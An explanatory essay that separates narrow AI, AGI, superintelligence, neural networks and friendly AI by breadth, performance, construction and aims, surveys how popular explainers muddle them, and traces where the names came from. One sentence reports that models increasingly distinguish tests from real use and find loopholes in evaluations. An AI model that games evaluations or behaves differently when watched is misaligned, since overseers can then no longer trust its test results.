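# Narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence, neural networks and friendly AI: what the terms mean and why they are confused

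## The five terms and the four questions they answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, recognising a face or holding a conversation. The term also refers to the machines themselves. Popular introductions often use five terms to divide up the subject. Narrow AI performs one task or a few related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most or all of the cognitive tasks a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Friendly AI is a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

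The five terms answer four separate questions about an AI system: how many kinds of task it can do, how well it does them, how its makers built it, and what it aims at. Listed together, they can be mistaken for five kinds of AI, or for steps from a weaker kind to a stronger one. "Narrow" and "general" describe breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. "Superintelligence" describes both breadth and performance. "Neural network" describes construction, and "friendly" describes aims. A program can be both a neural network and a narrow AI, just as a car can be both electric and small.

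### Breadth and performance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers by more than 100 experts, defines narrow AI as AI for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". Its examples are ranking web search results, classifying species of animals and playing chess. This definition doesn't depend on how well the AI performs, so a chess program is narrow whether it loses to beginners or no human can beat it. Some definitions do require a level of performance. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes narrow AI as performing a single function "at human level or better", which would exclude the chess program that loses to beginners.

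AGI is harder to define, because "most or all cognitive tasks" needs both a list of tasks and a pass mark. The Safety Report defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of the median human on most of them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, uses a weak sense of the term for roughly average human ability and a full sense for expert ability or better. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that some definitions require a machine that can do the tasks straight away, while others require only one that can learn to do them. A person who has never driven but could learn in a month would meet the second standard for driving but not the first. So AGI always involves some minimum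 standard of performance, even though the word "general" describes breadth.

Most of the AI products now in the news fall between systems that do one task and systems that can do nearly all tasks. They are usually called general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a variety of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned readers not to confuse this with artificial general intelligence, which is easy to do because the names are so similar. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were objecting to earlier research that treated generality as a simple choice between "narrow" and "general".

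Superintelligence requires both breadth and performance. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He used the breadth requirement to rule out companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are much worse than a single brain at, for instance, holding a conversation in real time. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, and a machine could easily meet Bostrom's definition while falling well short of theirs. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

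The term "superintelligence" becomes confusing when writers apply it to systems that outperform humans in only one domain. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) take the term "domain-specific" superintelligence from a later book by Bostrom and give as an example Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They distinguish this from superintelligence "strictly understood", which includes general ability. A reader who sees Deep Blue called a superintelligence without that distinction may well conclude that superintelligence in the strict sense arrived in the 1990s.

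### Construction and aims

Machine learning is a way of making software in which the developer supplies examples, or a score for good and bad results, instead of writing out the rules for a task. A procedure then adjusts the program until its output improves. Neural networks are one family of programs that learn this way. When a network makes a mistake in training, the procedure changes the strengths of the connections between its units, and over many repetitions the mistakes become rarer. The units are called "neurons" because they were loosely inspired by the brain, though the resemblance is limited.

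A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Such models are the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Because these products have been so successful, people now use the name of the method and the name of the field interchangeably. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023), a critique of AI vocabulary, observes that current debate mostly uses "AI" as a synonym for machine learning with neural networks. That usage leaves no word for AI built in other ways, such as Deep Blue. It also makes "neural network" sound like a level of ability, although a network may do nothing except sort photographs of birds.

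Of the five terms, friendly AI is the one that everyday English distorts most. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky added that the term did not imply copying human friendship instincts into a machine. Friendliness in this sense depends on how a system affects people, regardless of whether its manner is curt or charming. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article from the same year, probably added to the confusion by describing the idea as, among other things, "nice rather than hostile".

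"Alignment" is a more common term today than "friendly AI", and means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The two overlap, but an AI that faithfully serves a poisoner is aligned with its user and not friendly to anybody else. Neither term describes ability, which Bostrom (2012) treats as separate from goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

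### The same questions for four systems

The table answers the four questions for three real systems and one imaginary one. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The imaginary system comes from Yudkowsky, who pictures a sceptic objecting that an AI asked to solve a problem in pure mathematics might turn the whole Solar System into computing material and exterminate humanity in the process.

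| System | Breadth | Performance | Construction | Aim | Terms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | Beat the world champion | Fast search, with scoring rules that engineers wrote and tuned | Winning the game | Narrow AI |
| AlphaFold | Structures of proteins and, in its later version, other biological molecules | Better than the most capable scientists | Neural network | Accurate predictions | Narrow AI (by most accounts); neural network |
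| Large language model assistant (late 2026) | Very many tasks, including writing, programming and mathematics | Uneven: superhuman in many respects, weaker in others | Neural network | What its developers and users intend, as far as training succeeds | Neural network; authors disagree about narrow and general |
| Imagined superintelligence | Practically everything | Far above the best humans | Unspecified | A solution to one problem, at any cost to people | AGI; superintelligence; perhaps neural network; not friendly AI |

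Deep Blue and AlphaFold are both narrow, but only AlphaFold is a neural network. AlphaFold and the assistant are both neural networks, but AlphaFold predicts molecular structures, while the assistant can do a wider range of tasks, including drafting a contract. We therefore cannot infer how broad a system is from how it works inside, or the reverse. The imagined machine is both a superintelligence and a general AI, because a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is also general. It might be a neural network too, and if its goals were good for people, it would also be a friendly AI. The only restriction on combining the terms is that a narrow system cannot also be general or, in the strict sense, a superintelligence.

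Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine. It judged those positions with chess knowledge that its engineers had collected, partly from books, and then tuned by hand. Its strength at chess tempts people to imagine a mind behind it, but friendliness hardly applies to a machine that makes no plans beyond the board. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an online explainer, treats even some AGIs as too weak to count as either friendly or unfriendly.

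AlphaFold is harder to classify than it looks. *Keep the Future Human* lists it under narrow AI, and Genewein and colleagues say it is not ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain. The 2026 Safety Report, however, includes AlphaFold 3 in its table of general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. AlphaFold 3 does cover more kinds of molecule than earlier versions, but most of the disagreement comes from how people count tasks, and no definition of narrow AI in use specifies how finely to divide them. A biologist would see several tasks here, while nearly everyone else would see one.

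Writers disagree more about how to classify the assistant. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, though some think current models have gone beyond it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also classes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as narrow. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions in those same works, which refer to a single function or to precise tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention what AI runs had achieved by late 2026: they had produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Such runs used far more computing than an ordinary chat, but they covered more than one task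 or a few similar ones. "Narrow" here can only mean "not yet AGI". When writers use only two categories for breadth, they class any system that fails the test for general AI as narrow, however many things it can do.

That does not make the assistant an AGI. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", and the Safety Report, on evidence up to December 2025, found that leading systems excelled at difficult tests while failing at some basic tasks. Some writers, using looser definitions, say AGI is already here. The assistant's aims are also less certain than a single table cell suggests. The Safety Report notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so good conduct in tests is weaker evidence of good goals than it once was.

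### Consciousness

None of the five terms settles whether a system is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences of its own. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly leaves this open, and the Safety Report's definition of AGI concerns only performance on cognitive tasks. A machine could meet either definition with or without having experiences, and the term "narrow AI" doesn't rule them out either.

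Many descriptions of general AI nevertheless include consciousness. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes AGI as having "creativity, motivation, consciousness, and emotions", and *The Language Labyrinth* gives much the same list, with "maybe" before the emotions. Vocabulary is probably part of the reason. Both works treat "strong AI" as another name for AGI, but the philosopher John Searle had earlier used the term for a machine that really has a mind. The words "neural" and "friendly" also suggest consciousness, since brains and friends are things that feel.

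This is partly confusion, but some people also hold it as a considered position. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* records the view that an AI without subjective experience would only simulate intelligence, even if it met every performance benchmark for AGI. On that view, no test of ability could show that AGI had arrived, whereas people who define AGI by performance can at least argue over test results. The two camps may agree on every fact about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

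### Evidence about the confusion

There are two kinds of confusion about these terms. A reader may mistake one question for another, for example by taking "neural network" for a level of ability. Experts who know the distinctions may also set the threshold for a term like AGI in different places, which a beginners' glossary would not resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come reflects different definitions.

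Popular introductions and older texts show which meanings were available and when they changed, but not how readers understood them. Philosophical argument can establish that ability, goals and consciousness are separable in principle. Finding out whether people do separate them requires surveys, and experiments that change a single word in a question and compare the answers. Those experiments come closest to showing that a term itself causes a misunderstanding. Attempts at measurement show whether a boundary exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can be an AGI under one definition and not under another.

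News coverage and company statements show what the public hears and who might gain from a loose term. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Microsoft's phrase "Humanist Superintelligence", which combines a level of ability and a promise about aims in one product goal, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly prefers the term superintelligence to AGI. Such usage can suggest causes of the confusion but cannot prove that readers were misled. Laws and contracts reveal little about how the confusion arose, but they show the problems it causes when a court or a business partner has to decide whether a term covers a particular machine.

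## How popular introductions sort the terms

Many readers first meet these terms in a blog post, a popular book or a short explainer from a university, company or news outlet. This section compares an illustrative sample of these introductions, which shows what kinds of scheme and mistake occur but not how common each one is. Several come from companies that sell software or courses, and this section cites those only as examples of usage, not as authorities on AI.

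### Urban's three calibers

Urban (2015) wrote *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay on the illustrated blog Wait But Why, for people new to the subject. The essay opens with a time traveller from 1750 who arrives in 2015 and might die of shock. To shock someone as badly with the world of 1750, the traveller would have to fetch them from about 12,000 BC, because progress speeds up as societies advance. Urban then divides AI into three "calibers": artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), AGI and ASI.

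The calibers are therefore part of a forecast as well as a classification. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, summarised how AI is supposed to advance. An AI with the intelligence of a "village idiot" improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level. It is then better at improving itself, so its next leaps are larger and come faster.

On this ladder, moving from narrow to general AI means handling more kinds of tasks, while moving from general AI to superintelligence means performing better at them. A chess program that no human can beat is still narrow AI, so it ranks below a machine of average human ability at everything, even though it would beat that machine in every game. This ordering will confuse readers who take the ladder as a single scale of intelligence.

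Urban's essay reached influential people. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, counted Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. Ten years later, *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025) still recommended the series and renamed the calibers "The Three Levels of AI". The essay stayed in use, but later writers may not have taken the scheme from Urban, since the three terms were already available elsewhere.

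### Tegmark's glossary

*Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, includes a list of definitions, which the reading notes at sive.rs reproduce. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals and builds the other terms on that. Narrow intelligence can accomplish a narrow set of goals, such as playing chess or driving a car. AGI can accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, which is a stricter standard than definitions based on "most" tasks. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

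Tegmark's glossary defines consciousness in its own entry as subjective experience, and none of the entries for ability mentions it. Neural networks are not in the glossary. Tegmark explains them separately as a way of computing, which makes them harder to mistake for a level of intelligence.

The glossary defines friendly AI as "Superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours". Under this definition, an AGI that fell short of superintelligence could not be friendly, however good its goals were. A hurried reader might also mistake friendly AI for a fourth level above superintelligence. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the same book, credits the term to Yudkowsky and gives a broader definition, "AI whose goals are aligned with ours". Tegmark was discussing superintelligence at that point, which may explain why the glossary includes it in the definition.

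The excerpt does distinguish ability from aims. Tegmark invites readers to download a strong chess engine and try to beat it. The engine's goal prevails over the player's because the engine is better at chess, not because it has any ill will. Tegmark concludes that the risk from AGI "isn't malice but competence".

In a note at the end of the glossary, Tegmark blames many misunderstandings about AI on people using these words to mean different things. His own two versions of "friendly AI" show how easily that happens, even within one book.

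### Three stages, four types and a list of seven

In *Siri, Siri, in my hand*, an article on what AI means for organisations, Kaplan and Haenlein (2019) present narrow, general and superintelligent AI as "evolutionary stages". They also divide AI into analytical, human-inspired and humanized types. The word "evolutionary" implies that each stage develops out of the one before, which is not part of the definitions. Engineers could improve a chess program for decades without getting any closer to a machine that can also cook and practise law.

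The AI researcher Arend Hintze sorted machines in a different way, by what they remember and what they can represent. Robohub's *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), a republished article from The Conversation, sets out Hintze's types:

- **Reactive machines** respond to the present situation and keep no memory of earlier ones. Hintze calls Deep Blue the "perfect example".
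- **Limited-memory machines** use recent observations. A self-driving car has to watch another car over a period of time to work out its speed and direction, but it does not store what it saw as lasting experience.
- **Machines with a theory of mind** would represent the thoughts and feelings of others and adjust their behaviour accordingly.
- **Self-aware machines** would represent themselves. Hintze equates self-awareness with consciousness and calls building such systems the "final step of AI development".

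Hintze's types don't correspond to the five terms. He discusses Deep Blue and AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, as reactive machines, although only AlphaGo used a neural network. Both were narrow, but Hintze sorts machines by memory and self-knowledge, and a machine could in principle have a long memory while doing only one job.

Later introductions combine the two schemes. The online course company Coursera credits the four types to Hintze and presents the three levels of capability beside them. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* fits the four types inside the three levels, for a total of seven types. Reactive and limited-memory machines come under narrow AI, theory of mind under general AI, and self-awareness under "super AI".

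Part of this arrangement is defensible, because understanding other people is a cognitive task and a machine that could do everything a human mind can do would need some version of it. Pairing self-awareness with superintelligence is harder to defend. IBM describes super AI as having evolved to "feel emotions, have needs and possess beliefs and desires of their own", but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open. Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence* places self-awareness one level lower than IBM does, pairing it with "human-level intelligence".

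IBM acknowledges that AI categories differ and overlap from one source to the next. In its own list, for example, IBM describes "Emotion AI", software meant to recognise and respond to feelings, as a theory-of-mind AI "currently in development". But it treats theory-of-mind AI as a branch of general AI, which it calls "nothing more than a theoretical concept".

### University and news explainers

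IBM's list has spread to universities. *What is AI?*, from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, adapts it into two tables. Other universities use fewer categories. Newcastle University's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* has only two, narrow and general. It describes general AI in the present tense, as something that "can reason and adapt… just like we do", so a student could easily conclude that such a system already exists. Newcastle then introduces generative AI without placing it in either category.

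*Defining AI* (Warner, 2025), a glossary for librarians, divides AI into narrow AI, generative AI and super AI. "Generative" takes the place usually given to "general", and nothing in the list corresponds to AGI. The two words look alike, but "generative" describes what a system produces, not how wide a range of tasks it can do. A program that generates only birdsong would be both generative and narrow.

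Explainers therefore classify ChatGPT differently. IBM and UNLV call it narrow AI, Warner puts it in a middle category above narrow AI, and Newcastle doesn't classify it. OpenCV, the organisation behind a widely used computer-vision library, calls it a weak AI tool that is "incorporating some elements of Strong AI", by which it means AGI. The explainers may still agree about what ChatGPT can do.

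News explainers from September 2026 rely less on the ladder. Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* lists AGI, ASI and "alignment" among nine terms that readers need, and warns that many of them have no agreed definition. Jim VandeHei's *AI 101* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which it calls "basic AI", with agents, its example of "advanced AI". A chatbot tells a user how to plan a trip, whereas an agent can compare the hotels and make the booking. This distinction between answering and acting matches none of the five terms.

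These two explainers appeared four days apart and give very different impressions of the technology. According to Zeteo, chatbots can only generate text similar to their training material. VandeHei reports that heavy users are amazed that AI can solve mathematical problems nobody had solved before. Someone who read only Zeteo would place current systems much further from AGI than someone who read only VandeHei, even though neither explainer claims that AGI has arrived.

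The table compares the schemes themselves. Some of these writers explain other terms elsewhere in the same work, as Tegmark does with neural networks.

| Text | Which of the five terms its scheme includes | What the scheme sorts by | What exists today, according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban (2015) | Narrow AI, AGI, ASI | Breadth, then performance | Narrow AI |
| Hintze (2016) | None | Memory, and representation of other minds and of itself | Reactive machines and some limited memory |
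| Tegmark (2017) | Narrow AI, AGI, ASI, friendly AI | Breadth, performance and aims | The glossary gives definitions only |
| Kaplan and Haenlein (2019) | Narrow AI, AGI, ASI | Stage of evolution | Narrow AI |
| IBM | Narrow AI, AGI, ASI | Capability, combined with memory and emotion | Narrow AI only |
| UNLV | Narrow AI, AGI, ASI | The same as IBM | Narrow AI only |
| Newcastle University | Narrow AI, AGI | Breadth and likeness to human thought | Narrow AI; unclear about AGI |
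| Warner (2025) | Narrow AI, ASI; neural networks in a separate list of methods | Breadth, type of output and performance | Narrow and generative AI |
| OpenCV | Narrow AI, AGI, ASI | Capability, combined with personality and ethics | Narrow AI, with some "elements" of AGI |
| Zeteo (2026) | AGI, ASI; "alignment" instead of friendly AI | An unsorted glossary | AGI is still hypothetical |
| VandeHei (2026) | None | Whether AI answers or acts | Chatbots and agents |

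No scheme in the table includes all five terms. Narrow AI, AGI and ASI usually appear together, while neural networks and friendly AI mostly appear elsewhere or not at all. A reader who wants all five has to combine several sources that sort terms by different criteria.

### Recurring mistakes

UNLV has a table that lists "Siri, Alexa, ChatGPT" as examples of narrow AI, which it defines as performing "a single or narrow task" and labels "The only type of AI that exists today". But the paragraph above the table introduces generative AI as the "next level", which goes beyond traditional abilities such as "specific tasks". This contradicts the table, because ChatGPT is generative AI.

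IBM at least gives a reason for classifying ChatGPT as narrow AI, saying it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat". But chat is a way of communicating, and people can do many different tasks through it. A translator, a tax adviser and a programmer do different jobs even if they all deal with their clients only by email.

Another set of mistakes confuses how a system works with what it can do. UNLV's account of how AI works mentions only software that learns patterns from large datasets "without explicit programming". It later gives Deep Blue as an example of AI, although Deep Blue's engineers did not build it that way. VandeHei calls the large language model "the engine of AI", which is true of chatbots but not of a chess program or a spam filter. Neither writer states outright that all AI uses neural networks, but a beginner could conclude this because neither describes any other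 method.

Foresight for Development's *Artificial Intelligence II* makes the opposite error. Its definition of general AI reads "General AI, including deep learning", and says this refers to future systems. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers, and companies already use it in ordinary products. The definition therefore includes an existing method in a level of ability that nobody had reached. By contrast, Hyring's *AI Types of AI*, a software vendor's glossary, correctly explains that the three categories have "nothing to do with which technique a system uses". It classes every current system as narrow AI, which it defines as AI that handles one task or a limited family of related tasks.

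IBM's history can also mislead readers by referring to the "breakthrough development of artificial neural networks in 2012", which sounds as if they were invented that year. But a self-driving vehicle called ALVINN was already using a neural network in 1989, according to OpenCV's explainer.

Popular introductions tend to attribute feelings to the most advanced kinds of AI. The University of West Georgia's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* says super AI would be able to "feel, think, learn". Aurora University says it would have self-awareness and emotional intelligence. OpenCV says that narrow systems, unlike "their counterparts", lack consciousness and emotions, which implies that general and superintelligent systems would have them. But being better at tasks does not imply having consciousness or feelings. Emotional intelligence, in the sense of recognising what people feel, is an ability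 that a machine could have without feeling anything itself.

OpenCV does the same with morality. It lists being "morally sound" and "built to be safe" among the features of AGI, and it calls ASI an "ethical genius". This makes good goals part of the definition of ability. An AGI with bad goals would then be a contradiction in terms, and nobody would need a separate concept of friendly AI. OpenCV doesn't keep to this definition either. It names *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* as films featuring strong AI, though the machines in both make war on humanity. It also calls keeping ASI in line with human values "a top priority", which would be unnecessary if ASI were ethical by nature.

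Translation sometimes erases the distinction between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI. *З'явився глосарій штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of a glossary from the technology news site TechCrunch. The original gives three competing definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Ukrainian text introduces AGI by its full name but then shortens it to "ШІ", the ordinary abbreviation for AI. It therefore presents OpenAI's definition of AGI as a definition of AI, which would exclude narrow systems such as spam filters.

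### The case for the ladder, and its costs

The three-stage ladder has survived partly because it is short, its parallel names are easy to remember, and it can separate products people use from machines they have only imagined. The Open University's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Types*, a teaching page last modified in July 2026, uses the three types to clear up "a common misconception". It first asks students whether "artificial intelligence" makes them picture a voice assistant or a robot from science fiction. Sorting the two into different types keeps students from taking Siri's success as evidence that the robot exists.

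West Point Library makes the same distinction with film characters, placing the Terminator, Wall-E and HAL among the general and super AIs. These categories reveal little about an AI's aims, since the same group includes Wall-E, a gentle robot that compacts rubbish, and the Terminator, an assassin.

Existing products were easier to distinguish from speculative AI when the gap between them was wide. According to IBM, the first version of Siri, in 2011, understood only a set of highly specific requests, and people had to intervene to extend it. Nobody needed a careful definition to see that it was not AGI. People now disagree about where the line falls. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, without defining it. An explainer that states without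 qualification that "only narrow AI exists" takes a side in that dispute and presents it as a fact about vocabulary.

Much of the confusion comes from the lack of a category between narrow and general AI. *The case for artificial expert intelligence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed one for systems that learn in a general way within a limited field. The post was a reaction to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and its author disclaimed any expertise. A later post, *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto AGI*, asks how AI could jump from narrow to general with nothing in between. These posts are weak evidence about how AI systems work, but they identify a real gap in the vocabulary. A new category would not fully solve the problem, because writers would then have to decide where it begins and ends.

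Sharp steps also describe gradual progress poorly. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, points out that there was no exact day on which computers began to play chess at a human level, but they had passed that level by the time one could crush the world champion. On this account, the answer to whether ChatGPT is generally intelligent can be yes or no, depending on what the questioner means.

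TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022) rejects the idea that the three categories form a ladder. It calls the scheme a "false continuum" because the categories suggest that engineers who start with narrow AI will eventually reach ASI. The wording of other introductions gives this criticism some support. Kaplan and Haenlein write of "evolutionary stages", Urban's subtitle refers to a "road", and Kasadara's *AI, AGI, ASI*, a technology vendor's explainer, calls superintelligence "the final rung". These phrases all make stopping partway sound like a failure, though none of them proves that progress must continue.

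TechTalks also argues that mentioning AGI and ASI distorts how people judge present technology, and cites research on anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one hears. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of nine, and others whether he died before or after 140. Both figures were absurd, yet the first group's average guess at his age at death was 50 and the second group's was 67. This shows that an irrelevant number can shift a numerical estimate, but it is only suggestive about AI, since nobody in the experiment was judging a technology or using a set of categories. The article's comparison of AGI to unicorns is also less convincing now that prominent people in the industry say AGI exists.

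Some writers keep the ladder's familiar names but add finer grades. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* allows narrow AI to cover a single task or a "family of tasks". It divides AI with a broad range into "human-competitive" systems, which work at the level of a typical professional, and "expert-competitive" systems, which work at the level of an expert. Superintelligence must exceed what large groups of top experts could do together. By these definitions, a current assistant can handle a wide range of tasks without counting as an expert's equal. The finer grades take more effort to learn, which may be why beginners are more likely to meet the three-step version first.

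## Where narrow, general and superintelligent AI got their names

The names "narrow AI", "general AI" and "superintelligence" come from different decades and debates. When researchers founded the field in the 1950s, they used one term, "artificial intelligence", for machines that could do everything a mind can do. Later writers added the other names for their own purposes, and none of the texts that introduced them arranges them as a three-stage ladder.

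### One name for the whole ambition

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned for ten people to spend two months of 1956 studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the plan on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They hoped to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

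A machine that did all this would meet most current definitions of AGI. The proposers had little reason to call it "general", because few specialised programs existed to contrast with it. Their plan was still piecemeal. They split the problem into seven topics that could be studied separately, including language, creativity and "neuron nets" (an early name for neural networks), and expected a significant advance on "one or more" of their problems in a single summer.

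According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, human-like intelligence proved elusive, while machines became much better at specific tasks such as playing chess and diagnosing illness. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) believes that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to the field for its first sixty years, and that they fell short because the goal is very hard, not because they lacked ambition. Both accounts can be true, since someone might enter the field hoping to build a mind and then spend a career on speech recognition.

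"Artificial intelligence" thus became the ordinary name for programs that did one thing, and anyone who still meant what the Dartmouth group had meant by it needed another term. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel privately used "real AI", he recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### From a claim about minds to a label for ability

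Another candidate was "strong AI", but it already had a meaning. John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* introduced "weak AI" and "strong AI" as names for two views about computers. Searle accepted weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist could write a theory of memory as a program and check whether it forgets what people forget. He argued against strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program really understands things and has other mental states.

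Searle's attack was a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The answers read like a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since the person does everything a computer does. Some critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and room. Searle replied that the person could become the whole system by memorising the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

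The room in this story already performs as well as a native speaker. Searle asked whether anything in it understands, so the distinction between strong and weak AI did not depend on how many tasks a machine can do or how well it does them. On Searle's view, a computer that could do every job in a hospital might still understand nothing. The Dartmouth conjecture was only about simulating intelligence, so a person could accept it and reject strong AI.

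"Strong AI" gradually came to refer to what a machine can do, through several overlapping changes. Writers began to use it for a kind of machine instead of a view about machines. Some also began to treat behaviour as the test of whether a machine has a mind. In his 2011 essay *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel describes strong AI as Searle's hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it does. This credits Searle with a view he opposed, and it relies on behaviour, which he had argued could not settle whether a machine has a mind. Others left minds out of the definition. By 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, with "narrow AI" as its opposite.

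Once "strong" and "narrow" were opposites, "weak" could become another word for narrow. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) gives "Weak AI" as an alternative name for narrow AI. Built In's *Strong AI vs. Weak AI* describes narrow AI as "previously called weak AI", which is not what Searle meant by the term. Built In also keeps part of the older meaning, because it defines strong AI by "human-like consciousness and reasoning" but weak AI by its focus on specific tasks. By these definitions, a program that could do any office job but was not conscious would be neither strong nor weak AI.

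### Artificial general intelligence

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper warned of an arms race between countries with self-replicating molecular machines and advanced AI. Weapons production had always depended on workers who got tired, made mistakes and sometimes refused to fight. If machines replaced them all, a country could build up its forces extremely fast, and its rivals would be tempted to strike first.

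Gubrud needed a term for machines that could take over any job in a war effort, and used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for AI that would "rival or surpass" the human brain in speed and complexity, reason with general knowledge, and do essentially any industrial or military work that otherwise needs human intelligence. The examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. These systems did not have to be modelled on the brain or be "conscious". Many introductions now include consciousness when they describe AGI, but this definition, the earliest known, explicitly did not require it. Because it said "rival or surpass", it also covered both human-level and superhuman machines, which the ladder of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence puts on separate steps.

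Goertzel arrived at the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends by email for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives and began using it more widely. He says the book was published in 2005, whereas IBM says he popularised the term in 2007.

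Goertzel objected to "strong AI" for two reasons. Searle had already given the term a specific meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", sounded insulting to people who built existing systems. Goertzel pointed out that Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil had avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but Goertzel found that pairing unsatisfactory.

It is unclear whether Kurzweil coined "narrow AI". He used it for AI that performs a specific function which once required human intelligence, at least as well as people do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* may have taken this performance requirement from him, but most people who use the term today no longer apply it.

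Goertzel also saw problems with the term "AGI", since no real system could be completely general and nobody had a fully clear idea of what intelligence was. Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of it. The name appealed partly because it echoed the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But the echo could also mislead, because an IQ score ranks people on one scale, while "general" in AGI refers mainly to the range of tasks a machine can do. Goertzel himself distinguished the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

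For about a decade AGI remained the label of a small group. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term in their 2012 and 2013 survey of AI experts because they thought it would associate their questionnaire with particular people and opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions in which most people work.

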